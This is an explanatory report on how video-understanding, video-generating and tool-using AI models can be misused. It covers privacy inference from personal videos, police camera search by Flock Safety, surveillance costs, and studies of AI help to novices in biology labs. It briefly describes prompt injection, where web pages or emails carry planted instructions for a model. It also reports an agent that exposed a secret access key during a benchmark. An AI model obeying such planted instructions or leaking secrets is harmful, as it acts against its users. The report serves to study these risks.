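# Misuse of AI models that understand video, generate video and operate other software

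## What it means for a model to see video, make video and use other software

Large language models originally took in and produced only text. By late 2026, the leading models also take in photographs, sound and video, and related systems generate video with sound from a written description. Many models can also operate other software to search the web, send email, run code or click through a desktop. These abilities have many ordinary uses, but they also help people who want to spy on, defraud or humiliate others, and they make safeguards built for text harder to rely on.

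A modality is a kind of input or output, and a multimodal model handles more than one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review that more than 100 experts prepared with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It also counts robotic actions as a modality. For instance, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands.

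### From video frames to an answer

A vision-language model takes in images or video together with text and answers in text. Video is a series of still images, or frames, often 30 per second, so one minute can hold 1,800. Software first selects some of these frames. A visual encoder, a neural network trained on pictures paired with words, then converts each one into tokens, the numerical units that a language model processes. Text is also converted into tokens, each about a word or a piece of one. The language model receives the frame tokens alongside the user's question and writes its answer much as it would answer a question about a document.

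Processing every frame of a video would take too much computation, and *HAS* (2026) points out that it would also soon overflow the context window, the limit on how much a language model can take in at once. Most systems therefore take frames at regular intervals. In an example from *EchoPrune* (2026), a system keeps 32 frames out of 192, one in every six, and the moments that matter fall between the kept frames.

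Longer videos make this worse. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when the number of frames is fixed, the gap between them grows with the length of the video. With a cap of 64 frames, a ten-minute recording yields one frame about every nine seconds, and an hour-long recording yields one every 56 seconds.

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1,000 video questions that each depend on a brief event, such as a ball changing direction or a menu flashing up on a screen. Of the 609 events timed, 87.7% lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, while people answered 84.33% of a sample of 200 correctly.

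Sampling more frames per second helps some models, up to a point. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% at one frame per second, 38.3% at five and 36.6% at sixteen. Liu and colleagues also had two people inspect the frames that several open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) received at eight frames per second. They judged the frames sufficient for at least 278 of 300 questions. The models still scored only between 21.2% and 31.6% on those questions, so a good part of the loss happens after sampling, when the model misinterprets frames that contain enough information. *Time Blindness* (2025) reports an extreme case in which four models scored zero at every rate from one to 30 frames per second on videos whose content shows only through motion, while people got gradually worse as the rate fell. Those models, which include GPT-4o, are now old.

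These scores are not reassuring about surveillance, because Liu and colleagues excluded any question that a viewer could answer from a lasting feature of the scene. Such features are much of what someone hunting for private facts would look for, such as the front of a house, a uniform on a chair or a letter on the kitchen table. Even sampling one frame per second captures them many times.

### From noise to a clip

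A video generator does roughly the reverse, turning words into frames. The common method is diffusion, which OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes for the company's first public video generator.

Training starts with real clips, which the developer compresses and cuts into small blocks, each covering part of the picture for a short time. OpenAI calls these blocks spacetime patches, which play the same role in video as tokens do in text. The developer then adds random noise, and the network learns to estimate what to remove to recover the clip. Every clip comes with a highly detailed caption, so the network also learns which pictures go with which words.

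To make a new video, the system starts from pure noise, like the static on an untuned television. At each step, the network uses the prompt, converted into numbers, to estimate which part of the current pattern is noise, and the system removes some of it. After many steps, the blocks hold a coherent scene, and a decoder expands them into full-size frames. Because the network works on many frames at a time, a dog that walks behind a tree still looks like the same dog when it reappears.

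A video generator can also start from a photograph and animate it. A forger may therefore need only a few pictures of a person to make a deepfake, which is synthetic or altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. A generated clip has no original recording to compare it with, so some developers attach provenance data, a record of where a file came from, alongside the footage or hidden inside it.

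Developers also sample frames when they check a model's output. To protect children, OpenAI ran classifiers, models that sort content into allowed and disallowed, on Sora's clips. The classifiers scanned two frames per second of video.

There is no good single score for how convincing generated video has become. The closest is a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which participants correctly identified AI-generated videos 10.7% of the time, or 21.6% with warning labels. These rates depend on the viewers and the chosen clips as much as on the generators. The research was published before December 2025, and newer generators have presumably not made fakes easier to spot.

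### From one tool call to an agent

The third ability is tool use, in which a model calls other software through an application programming interface (API), the set of commands that one program accepts from another. In the AI industry, "using the API" usually means that a developer pays for access to a model and sends it prompts, but in tool use the model itself sends commands to other software, such as a calendar, a search engine or a bank's website.

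Suppose a user asks an assistant to move tomorrow's dentist appointment. The developer has already given the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the fields it needs. The model can only write text, so it writes a short structured request containing the name of the calendar-search tool and tomorrow's date. A separate program recognises the request, runs the search and adds the result, one appointment at ten o'clock, to the model's input. The model then writes either another request, perhaps to look up free slots, or a reply to the user.

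The model reaches the calendar only through the program between them, which a developer can set to refuse certain calls, ask the user to confirm them or keep a log. The results returned to the model deserve as much suspicion as the calls it sends, because a web page or email may contain instructions that a stranger planted for the model to follow, an attack known as prompt injection.

An agent is a model that repeats this cycle, choosing an action and receiving the result until the job is done. Operating a desktop works the same way, except that the result is often a picture. In the usual test, described in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the agent receives a screenshot, issues a mouse movement, click or keystroke, and receives another screenshot. The run ends when the task is complete, something crashes or the agent reaches its step limit. Some systems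 combine methods. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), one component clicks and types while another sends typed commands directly to the operating system.

These loops can run long. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, consists of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a tutorial, find receipts in an inbox, match them to bank charges and notice a new email that changes the claim halfway through. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when it made one call at a time.

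The benchmark produces two scores that are easy to confuse. Each task has 27.25 checkpoints on average, and the agent's result on a task is a number between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) describes the partial score as the average of those results, times 100, and the full-completion score as the percentage of tasks on which the agent got exactly 1. If an agent's results on four tasks are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its partial score is 70%, but its full-completion score is 25% because it finished only one task.

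The gap between partial scores and completed tasks is just as wide in practice. The best run in *OSWorld 2.0*, by Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed 20.6% of tasks. Models can also rank differently on the two measures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7, 49.5% to 48.9%, but completed far fewer tasks, 13.0% to 18.2%.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on this benchmark, at roughly 40 minutes per task. This figure seems more likely to include partial credit than to count only finished tasks. That would make it a solid gain over the earlier partial score of 54.8%, whereas a completion rate of 72.6% would be more than triple June's 20.6%. OpenAI gives 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be an enormous jump from GPT-5.5's completion rate of 13.0% but a far smaller one from its partial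 score of 49.5%.

Task sets and tools vary too. *RSIAgent* used an offline subset of 82 tasks, and *LongHorizon-Harness* allowed typed commands, while most of the official baselines only click and type.

The partial score may be more useful for assessing misuse, because a criminal who is willing to finish the last steps by hand can profit from an agent that gets halfway through a task, while an office that wants its expenses filed needs the whole job done.

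### Misuse and malfunction

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are harms that come from widespread adoption, such as lost jobs. Misuse means that a person uses the system to cause harm on purpose. In a malfunction, the system does not behave as its developer or user wanted.

The same event can be a malfunction or misuse, depending on whether someone intended the harm. During the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, an agent uploaded a software project as instructed and exposed a secret access key in one of the files. This was a malfunction, because nobody had asked the agent to expose the key. If an employee had told it to publish the key to hurt the company, the same upload would have been misuse. The distinction affects which remedy makes sense, because a more careful agent would have prevented the accident but might have been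 even more useful to the malicious employee.

Prompt injection is a borderline case of misuse. The model acts against the wishes of its user, who is the victim, but the attack still counts as misuse because an outsider planned the harm.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Someone can use a model to do harm without the model making much difference. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the means they already had. An uplift study measures it by comparing a group given the model with a group that has, say, only the internet.

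Suppose 1,000 untrained people attempt some harmful task with a search engine, and 100 succeed. Another 1,000 similar people also get a new model, and 150 succeed. The new model's uplift is 50 people per 1,000, or five percentage points. But if 140 people in the second group would have succeeded with a free model that was already available, the new model adds only ten successes. Marginal risk is this narrower quantity, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow.

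Marginal risk is the fairer test of a single release, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it misses how small increases add up. If five releases in a row each add ten successes per 1,000, they add 50 in total, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

Both measures, as used here, also hold the number of attempts fixed. According to Bengio and colleagues, many tools for making fake content are free or cheap, require no expertise and can be used anonymously. If such a tool raises the number of people who try from 1,000 to 3,000, and the success rate stays at one in ten, successes rise from 100 to 300. For deepfakes, this increase in attempts may matter more than any gain in skill.

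### Four questions for every case

Cases as different as a cloned voice and a hijacked robot become easier to compare when the same questions apply to each:

- What did the model newly make possible, compared with the tools people already had?
- Who misused it, or who could?
- How did the safeguards perform? Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which a model produces the harmful output or action.
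- How strong is the evidence? A confirmed crime, a laboratory test and a company's account of its own product support different conclusions.

Bengio and colleagues have firm answers to some questions about the misuse of generated content and weak answers to others. The harms are well documented. Scammers have used cloned voices and deepfakes to pose as executives and relatives, and some victims authorised transfers of millions. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. One estimate is that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, which indicates the main kind of abuse but not how many people suffer it.

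The safeguards against misuse look weak. Skilled users can remove watermarks, and people running open-weight models can bypass a developer's restrictions altogether. Detection software does about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the test sets its makers usually use. Better detection would not prevent all harm, because some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful even when everyone knows it is synthetic.

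The evidence is thinnest on how often misuse happens and how severe it is. Most of it comes from databases of reported incidents, where a rising count can reflect more misuse, more reporting or both. Many cases never reach a database because people and institutions that lose money to AI-assisted fraud are often too embarrassed to report it.

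## Drawing private facts from personal videos and camera footage

A half-minute clip of someone's walk home may show a street sign, a work badge and the inside of a flat. A patient stranger could always have pieced such details together, but a vision-language model can do it for thousands of clips, and it can search public camera recordings in much the same way. The main evidence on personal videos is an experiment with volunteers. Much of the evidence on public cameras concerns Flock Safety, a US company that sells camera search to police forces.

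### Guessing facts about people from their videos

In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 videos of everyday life from 58 people in China who had already published them on platforms such as Bilibili, TikTok and YouTube. Half the videos lasted less than 26 seconds. The researchers excluded concert recordings, screen captures and edited compilations. A person was visible in about four out of five of the remaining videos.

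Seven models then tried to infer seven facts about the person who made each video: gender, age band, education, marital status, income band, place of residence and occupation (from a list of 22). The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stronger models have since replaced. All seven worked from the pictures alone, without sound. For comparison, 60 people with an average age of 23 each watched ten videos and guessed the same facts, with no time limit.

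Both the models and the human raters could answer "unknown". The models did so constantly, but the raters only for location. The table gives results for the raters and for two models from the Chinese company Alibaba that processed the full videos. Each cell shows the percentage of answers that were correct, with the percentage of cases with no answer in brackets.

| Attribute | Human raters | Qwen-VL-Max | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
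|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67.1 (0) | 79.0 (25.5) | 88.3 (56.5) |
| Age | 55.7 (0) | 49.9 (19.0) | 53.4 (56.8) |
| Education | 38.0 (0) | 35.7 (29.0) | 32.3 (74.4) |
| Marital status | 47.6 (0) | 66.6 (63.3) | 88.3 (89.6) |
| Income | 22.8 (0) | 18.4 (26.2) | 16.0 (85.8) |
| Location | 31.1 (32.7) | 37.3 (25.7) | 45.1 (70.4) |
| Occupation | 29.9 (0) | 35.1 (24.5) | 46.4 (69.6) |

Zhang and colleagues go too far in calling the models' ability superhuman because the best model beat the average person on every attribute. The main problem is in the numbers in brackets. Out of 100 videos, Qwen-VL-Max named a gender for about 74 and got 59 right, while the human raters answered for all 100 and got 67 right. If an unanswered video counts as a miss, this model beats people only on location. This scoring is a bit harsh on the model, which would have guessed some of the remaining cases correctly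 if forced to answer. Still, counting only the answered videos favours the model, because it skips the hard ones while people attempt them all.

The paper reports 76.9% accuracy on occupation for GPT-4o-mini, more than double the human score, but the model answered in only 3.5% of cases. This figure is missing from the paper's main results table. The best occupation score in that table is 68.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which declined to answer more than half the time.

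The human baseline is also weak. The raters produced 600 sets of guesses, six per video, so they covered only about 100 of the 508 videos. They hardly agreed with one another, and their individual accuracy on occupation ranged from 6.7% to 61.1%. On marital status, answering "single" every time would have scored 51.6%, better than the raters' 47.6%. The raters were young adults guessing about strangers, and a trained investigator might do much better.

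The ability can still cause harm. A model that usually declines to answer is of little use to someone who wants one particular person's occupation, but a company or criminal sorting through a million videos might still find it useful. If GPT-4o-mini performed the same at that scale, it would name an occupation for 35,000 people and be right about nearly 27,000 of them.

The experiment also probably understates the risk. The volunteers knew what the researchers would do with their videos, so they may have held back the most revealing ones. A platform has the sound as well as the pictures, and often years of clips from the same account.

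### Whether motion matters, and which videos reveal most

Zhang and colleagues argue that video exposes people in a new way, because a model can draw conclusions from behaviour over time as well as from objects. To test this, they shuffled the frames of the videos they gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Its accuracy on marital status fell from 72.0% to 61.1%, which suggests that it had used the order of events. But it scored 71.0% on single images, almost as well as on the intact videos. It was more accurate on age with video (54.3%) than with single images (46.9%), but slightly more accurate on education and location with images.

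Across all attributes, full video beat the average single frame by 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. A set of 15 frames beat the average single frame by 4.9 points. So most of the risk seems to come from having several views of someone's surroundings, which a photo album could also provide.

The wording of the request mattered more for some attributes than for others. When the researchers asked the model to reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 32.5% to 42.9% on occupation and from 36.3% to 44.4% on location, but its guesses about income seemed to get worse. A determined user can therefore get more accurate guesses from a model than a casual one, though no single wording worked best for every attribute.

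Some kinds of video revealed much more than others. Models identified age correctly in 80% of fashion videos but only about 22% of videos about pets or travel. Close-ups revealed more than distant shots, and accuracy rose with the share of the video in which a person was visible.

Blurring the people in a video gives them only limited protection. When the researchers blurred every person in the frame and ran the inference again, accuracy fell by 7.2 points for occupation, 5.9 for age and 5.0 for gender. Accuracy did not change significantly for education, marital status, income or location, because the models were relying on the rest of the scene. Blurring only the face would presumably protect people even less.

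### Why the models' explanations are a poor guide

Suppose a woman wants to post a video without revealing where she lives. She could ask a model to guess her location and name the objects that led to the guess, then remove those objects from the video. This only works if the objects the model names are the ones that affected its guess.

Zhang and colleagues checked by asking models which objects had contributed to each guess and by how much. They then obscured one type of object at a time and measured the change in accuracy. Televisions did help with guessing income, since hiding them cut accuracy by 5.0 points. For location, the model had put the contribution of mobile phones at 92.9%, but hiding them made its guesses 8.6 points more accurate. The woman who edited out her phone would therefore have made herself easier to find.

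Stated and measured importance matched fairly closely for gender, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. For location, the correlation was 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance.

The models' stated confidence was also an uneven guide to whether they were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to state higher confidence in its correct guesses when it received sampled frames, but not when it received the full video. Qwen2.5-VL-72B often stated higher confidence about occupations it got wrong. This makes it hard for a snooper to tell good guesses from bad ones. It may be worse for the person in the video, who can still lose a loan or an interview because of a confident wrong guess about their income or job.

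### Searching camera footage in ordinary words

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), explains in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025) that older software for analysing surveillance video could detect only a fixed list of things. To add horses, a developer had to train the program on a huge number of horse pictures. A vision-language model might recognise a zebra without having been shown one, because it has also learned from text that zebras look like horses with stripes.

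Stanley expects the technology to become more capable, because it no longer needs a list of categories, cheap enough for shops and small security firms, and easy to use, because a guard can type a request in everyday English instead of choosing from a menu. One of his examples is "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". An older program with no category for race could not have carried out that request. With a language model, the limits have to come from somewhere else, such as a law or a filter on what people may type.

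Stanley is careful not to overstate how well the technology works. When the trade publication IPVM tested one security company's product, some results were impressive and others were terrible. He worries that an unreliable system will lead to false accusations once people stop double-checking it, and that a reliable one will let its owner record far more about everyone who walks past.

### Flock Safety

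Flock Safety is best known for cameras that read licence plates. It operates more than 120,000 of them across the United States, according to the ACLU. The company also sells a tool that searches video for people. Its product page, *Flock FreeForm*, gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as an example search. The tool returns matching scenes from video cameras, including those that other police forces, businesses and neighbours have agreed to share. Users can also set an alert for the next match.

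Police already search camera footage for people by their appearance. For *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, 404 Media reviewed records of at least hundreds of searches for people, some covering many hundreds of cameras at once. Officers looked for a "person on skateboard" and for people with tattoos, and some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. The records do not show how many of these searches were improper, since officers may well have been working from a witness's description of a robber's race and clothing.

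The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found from search logs that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyping terms for Romani people when searching for licence plates. Officers ran hundreds of these searches between June 2024 and October 2025, many without mentioning a suspected crime.

Flock usually responds to privacy concerns by saying that it does not use face recognition. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* quotes the company as saying that its "ALPR system does not recognize faces or identify people", which is a statement about its automatic licence plate readers. The search for people runs on full video cameras, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, which describes an investigation by the magazine WIRED. The investigation also found a watch list that monitors part of a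 city until someone who fits a description appears.

License plate readers are also becoming more like video cameras. According to the ACLU of Maine, Flock has announced live feeds and 15-second clips from its plate readers, along with searches in natural language.

Flock's claim about faces may be true, but it offers less protection than it seems to. An officer who follows a distinctive tattoo and a green rucksack from camera to camera can learn which house a man enters, and may then find his name in public records. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, again drawing on WIRED's reporting, describes another tool, OS Investigate, which searches for people and vehicles by their patterns of movement. Police can start a search without a plate, name or crime. Flock says it is still testing the tool.

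### The changes of August 2026 and the ACLU's answer

On 13 August 2026, after months of criticism, Flock's chief executive announced new safeguards. According to *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026), the default storage time for licence-plate data drops from 30 days to seven. A new function called Evidence Mode lets detectives keep particular records for longer. Cities can choose the types of offence for which other forces may search their cameras, and could, for example, rule out immigration enforcement.

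Other measures were already available as options, and Fortune (2026) reported that many of them would become compulsory by 1 January. Every police customer will have to use software that flags unusual searches, and the system will lock out a user whose behaviour looks abnormal until an administrator reviews it. Officers will also have to enter a case code for each search, except in an emergency.

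The shorter storage time is probably the most valuable of these, because nobody can misuse a deleted record. Langley reports that over 90% of searches without a full plate number take place within a week, so the police would lose little. But existing police customers keep their current storage periods unless they choose to switch, and Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private-Sector Customers* confirms that businesses keep theirs too. Langley's announcement doesn't mention FreeForm or how long customers may keep the video FreeForm searches.

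The ACLU (2026) responded point by point on the same day. It called the shorter storage time a possible step forward, though it recommends 48 hours. Its main doubt was about Evidence Mode. The change is an improvement if the function keeps only the records that detectives judge relevant to a case, but Flock could hold more data than before if the system keeps everything that each search touches.

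The ACLU was harsher about the rules on reasons for searching, because Flock had tried such rules before. In June 2025 the company introduced a tool to block forbidden searches, such as those related to abortion in states that prohibit sharing such data. Officers found that they could get a search through by typing "investigation", or even "hehehe". Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, which showed officers the acceptable answers. A case code is somewhat better than a free-text reason, but only if someone compares it with real case files.

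The two sides also disagree about the software that flags unusual searches. Langley says its reviews have been associated with the arrests of several officers. The ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the software might catch 95% of them or 5%, and that it needs an independent evaluation. The ACLU seems right, because the number of arrests doesn't show how many officers the software misses.

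### What investigators gain

The main argument for these tools is that they save time. On Flock's product page, an operator at the police department in Elk Grove, California, describes going through 6,000 results to find one car, when FreeForm would bring up three. Langley claims that Flock's technology helps to solve more than a million crimes a year and that in July 2026 it detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. These are the company's own totals, which cover plate readers as well as video search and do not measure how many of the cases the police would have solved anyway.

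Flock's product page gives no independent figures for FreeForm's accuracy. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) presents the nearest public test of the general approach, using a research system. Some of the researchers work for CY4GATE, an Italian security company. The system takes one frame per second from a recording and asks a model a yes-or-no question about each frame, such as whether it shows a fight. An investigator then looks at the frames the model flagged.

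The researchers ran four fairly small open-weight models on 950 crime videos. Qwen2.5-VL, the most selective, flagged at least one frame in 67% of the videos. To check the models' accuracy, the researchers inspected 5,909 frames by hand. Qwen2.5-VL had flagged only 25% of the frames in which a person could recognise the crime, and 6% of the others. InstructBLIP had flagged most frames of both kinds, 95% of those with a recognisable crime and 82% of those without.

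A system that misses three frames out of four can still find a robbery, because a robbery lasts many seconds and an investigator needs only one good frame to get to the right moment. The claim that the system cuts review time by 85% is more doubtful. Cavasin and colleagues compared the model's running time with the length of the video, but they did not time any investigators, who would still have to check the flagged frames and might otherwise have skimmed the original at high speed.

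The comparison also assumes that the investigator knows which crime to look for. Qwen2.5-VL needed about 23 minutes to answer one question about 156 minutes of video. Asking separately about all 13 types of crime in the collection would take almost five hours, nearly twice the length of the video.

### Models that steer the camera

A fixed camera misses whatever happens outside its view, and someone far away may fill only a few pixels. In *Thinking with Cameras*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model called CamVLM to choose where to look. Once per second, the model can move its view up, down or sideways, zoom in or out, or stay put. Some of the team work at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company.

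The researchers simulated camera movement by treating each full video frame as the whole scene and at first showing the model only the middle ninth of it. On a set of questions about traffic videos, which CamVLM had not trained on, it scored 47.4% with a fixed view and 57.0% when it could move the view. An ordinary model of the same size improved from 41.3% to 45.9%.

On the team's own surveillance videos, CamVLM named the right type of event 70.5% of the time when steering, compared with 75.6% when it received the full frame. It also described running as walking and overlooked people falling over. A real camera would add delays and mechanical limits.

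The change could still be significant for surveillance, because a human operator can zoom in on only one passer-by at a time, while a model on every camera could zoom in on people all day. The researchers say they study events and do not identify individuals, but a close-up of someone's face is useful for either purpose.

### What it costs to watch 1,000 cameras

A thousand cameras running around the clock record 24,000 hours of footage a day. If each guard watched one screen for an eight-hour shift, watching it all would take 3,000 shifts a day and cost $480,000 at $20 an hour. More realistically, each guard might watch ten screens, which would take 300 shifts and cost $48,000 a day, but the guards would miss a lot.

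Stanley estimated in March 2025 that a model such as Google's Gemini could analyse an hour of video for roughly ten cents. At that price, analysing continuous footage from the 1,000 cameras would cost $2,400 a day, or about $876,000 a year.

Providers charge by the token, so the estimate is easy to update when prices change. Google's guidance for developers has put video at roughly 300 tokens per second, or 1.08 million an hour. At ten cents per million tokens, an hour costs about 11 cents, close to Stanley's figure. At a dollar per million, the daily bill for all 1,000 cameras would be nearly $26,000, still about half the cost of the thinly staffed control room. These estimates exclude the cost of the model's written answers, storage and networking.

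They also leave out the people who check the alarms. Cavasin and colleagues ran their models on 50 videos with no crime in them, and Qwen2.5-VL flagged only 0.07% of the frames. A camera sampled once per second produces 86,400 frames a day, so that rate would produce about 60 false flags per camera each day, or 60,000 across the network, for a single question. Checking each flag for ten seconds would take 168 hours of work a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. The real workload could be much smaller, because many of these flags would come from the same few scenes and a stricter threshold would remove others.

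An owner who only wants a searchable record can skip this work, because a false match in a search takes the user a glance to dismiss, while a false alarm may send a patrol car. Keeping a record of everyone and searching it later is therefore less work than watching for crimes as they happen, but it is also more intrusive.

### Names, smart glasses and the law

Face recognition adds a name to the description. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, combined Meta's camera glasses with existing online services and obtained the names of strangers they met, and in some cases their home addresses. Leaving face recognition out of the glasses was not enough to prevent this use, because the students could add it by connecting products that anyone could get. The demonstration did not measure how often the system named the wrong person.

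Governments are the other obvious users. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for a tool to monitor social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services. In October 2025 the company described a user who had asked for help with a proposal to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Both cases involved text and code, so they are evidence that people who work on state surveillance use commercial models, but not that they use them to analyze camera footage. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in such reports.

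The European Union's AI Act forbids the police to use live biometric identification in public places, which means matching people's faces or other bodily features against a database as they pass. It makes exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. The Act also bans collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database. It classifies searching recorded footage for a face as high-risk, which imposes specific duties rather than an outright ban.

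The ban on live identification does not appear to cover a search for a man in a blue shirt and a cowboy hat, because clothing is not a bodily feature and the search does not compare him with a database of known people. The ban might cover a search based on how someone walks if it were used to identify them.

The AI Act separately prohibits using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work. None of the seven attributes that Zhang and colleagues tested on everyday videos is on that list. Data-protection law may still cover a company that guesses people's income from footage of their living rooms, but the Act's bans were written to address inferences from faces and bodies, and the models in that experiment could often infer attributes without seeing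 either.

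## Visual help for novices in a biology laboratory

Written instructions leave out much of what an experienced biologist knows. A manual can give a temperature or a waiting time, but it is harder to describe what a healthy sample looks like or how steady a hand has to be. Students usually learn this from a supervisor who watches them work. Researchers call such know-how tacit knowledge, and the lack of it is one obstacle for an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon.

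A model that can interpret photographs or video might take a supervisor's place. A novice could photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. A safety filter might also fail to flag the request, because a picture taken in a weapons workshop may look just like one from a university course.

### An exam with pictures

The best-known measure of this ability is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, including ones that people normally learn to solve by experience. Many questions come with an image. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which 172 of 279 questions need one.

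Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported scores of 58% for that model, 59% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5. The differences between these three scores mean little, because when Anthropic updated how it runs the test, Opus 5 dropped from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

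The score also mixes visual skill with ordinary knowledge. In the 279-question version, a model that got every text question right and every image question wrong would still score 38%. A score of 58% on that version would require at least 55 correct answers to image questions. The newest models can therefore probably use the pictures to some extent, but the total doesn't show how well.

A high score on the exam is poor evidence that a model could help a novice complete the work. In the exam, an expert has already noticed the problem, chosen a useful picture and described the situation in the right terms. A novice would have to do all of that and then carry out the advice by hand, often over several days. Experts who do this work for a living scored 22%, so the exam evidently measures something other than the ability to do it.

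### A trial with 153 beginners

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to complete five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. The researchers set a goal for each task but supplied no method, and the volunteers had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

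The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, which had beaten the virologists on the VCT. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course in using such models. The models ran without the developers' safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute but did not test the safeguards.

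Four people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned the trial around success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and a separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

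Results on the individual tasks were better for the models. On one core task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among the volunteers who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. Models seem to have helped people get started and go further, even though they didn't help more people reach the end.

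### The estimate of 1.4 times

Because each task gave only limited evidence, Hong and colleagues combined all five in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. As the trial's measure of uplift, they estimate that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

If 20 out of 100 beginners would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 28 would succeed with a model. The interval runs from 15, which would mean that the model made success less likely, to 52. Hong and colleagues estimate an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit.

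The same analysis gives a 1.32-fold gain for the core sequence as a whole, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the figures for the individual tasks would instead give a nearly threefold gain over three tasks.

For security, the upper end of the interval matters more than the middle. The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 tripled a beginner's chances on an average task. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst case, because newer models may be better and some users will be more skilled at getting help from them. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do.

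### Did showing the models pictures help?

Volunteers with access to the models could show them photographs of their work, and 60% uploaded images. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed. This is weak evidence against visual help, because people may upload images mainly when an experiment is going badly. The trial randomised only access to the models, and a better test would randomly assign people to models with or without vision. It also did not test the scenario that worries people most, a model that watches the work continuously and interrupts when it detects a mistake.

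Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey practical skills better than a written exchange does. If so, a beginner may gain more from watching a skilled person do the work than from having a model watch their own attempts, and video generators could contribute to misuse by producing demonstrations. Researchers have already built a benchmark for generated instructional videos of laboratory procedures, *LabInstruct* (2026). Generated demonstrations could also mislead beginners, who would be unlikely to notice the errors.

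### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The volunteers' low success rates may be due to a lack of manual skill or to wrong information from the models. Better-informed models might not help much if the problem was manual skill, but they could change the result if it was wrong information.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports how SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND analysed the volunteers' conversations with the models. The models often gave incorrect advice, so the lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. SecureBio helped create the VCT and has an interest in the subject, but the trial's records support the finding that the earlier models' advice was often incorrect. Volunteers with models first requested materials sooner than the others but were about as likely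 to request the right ones.

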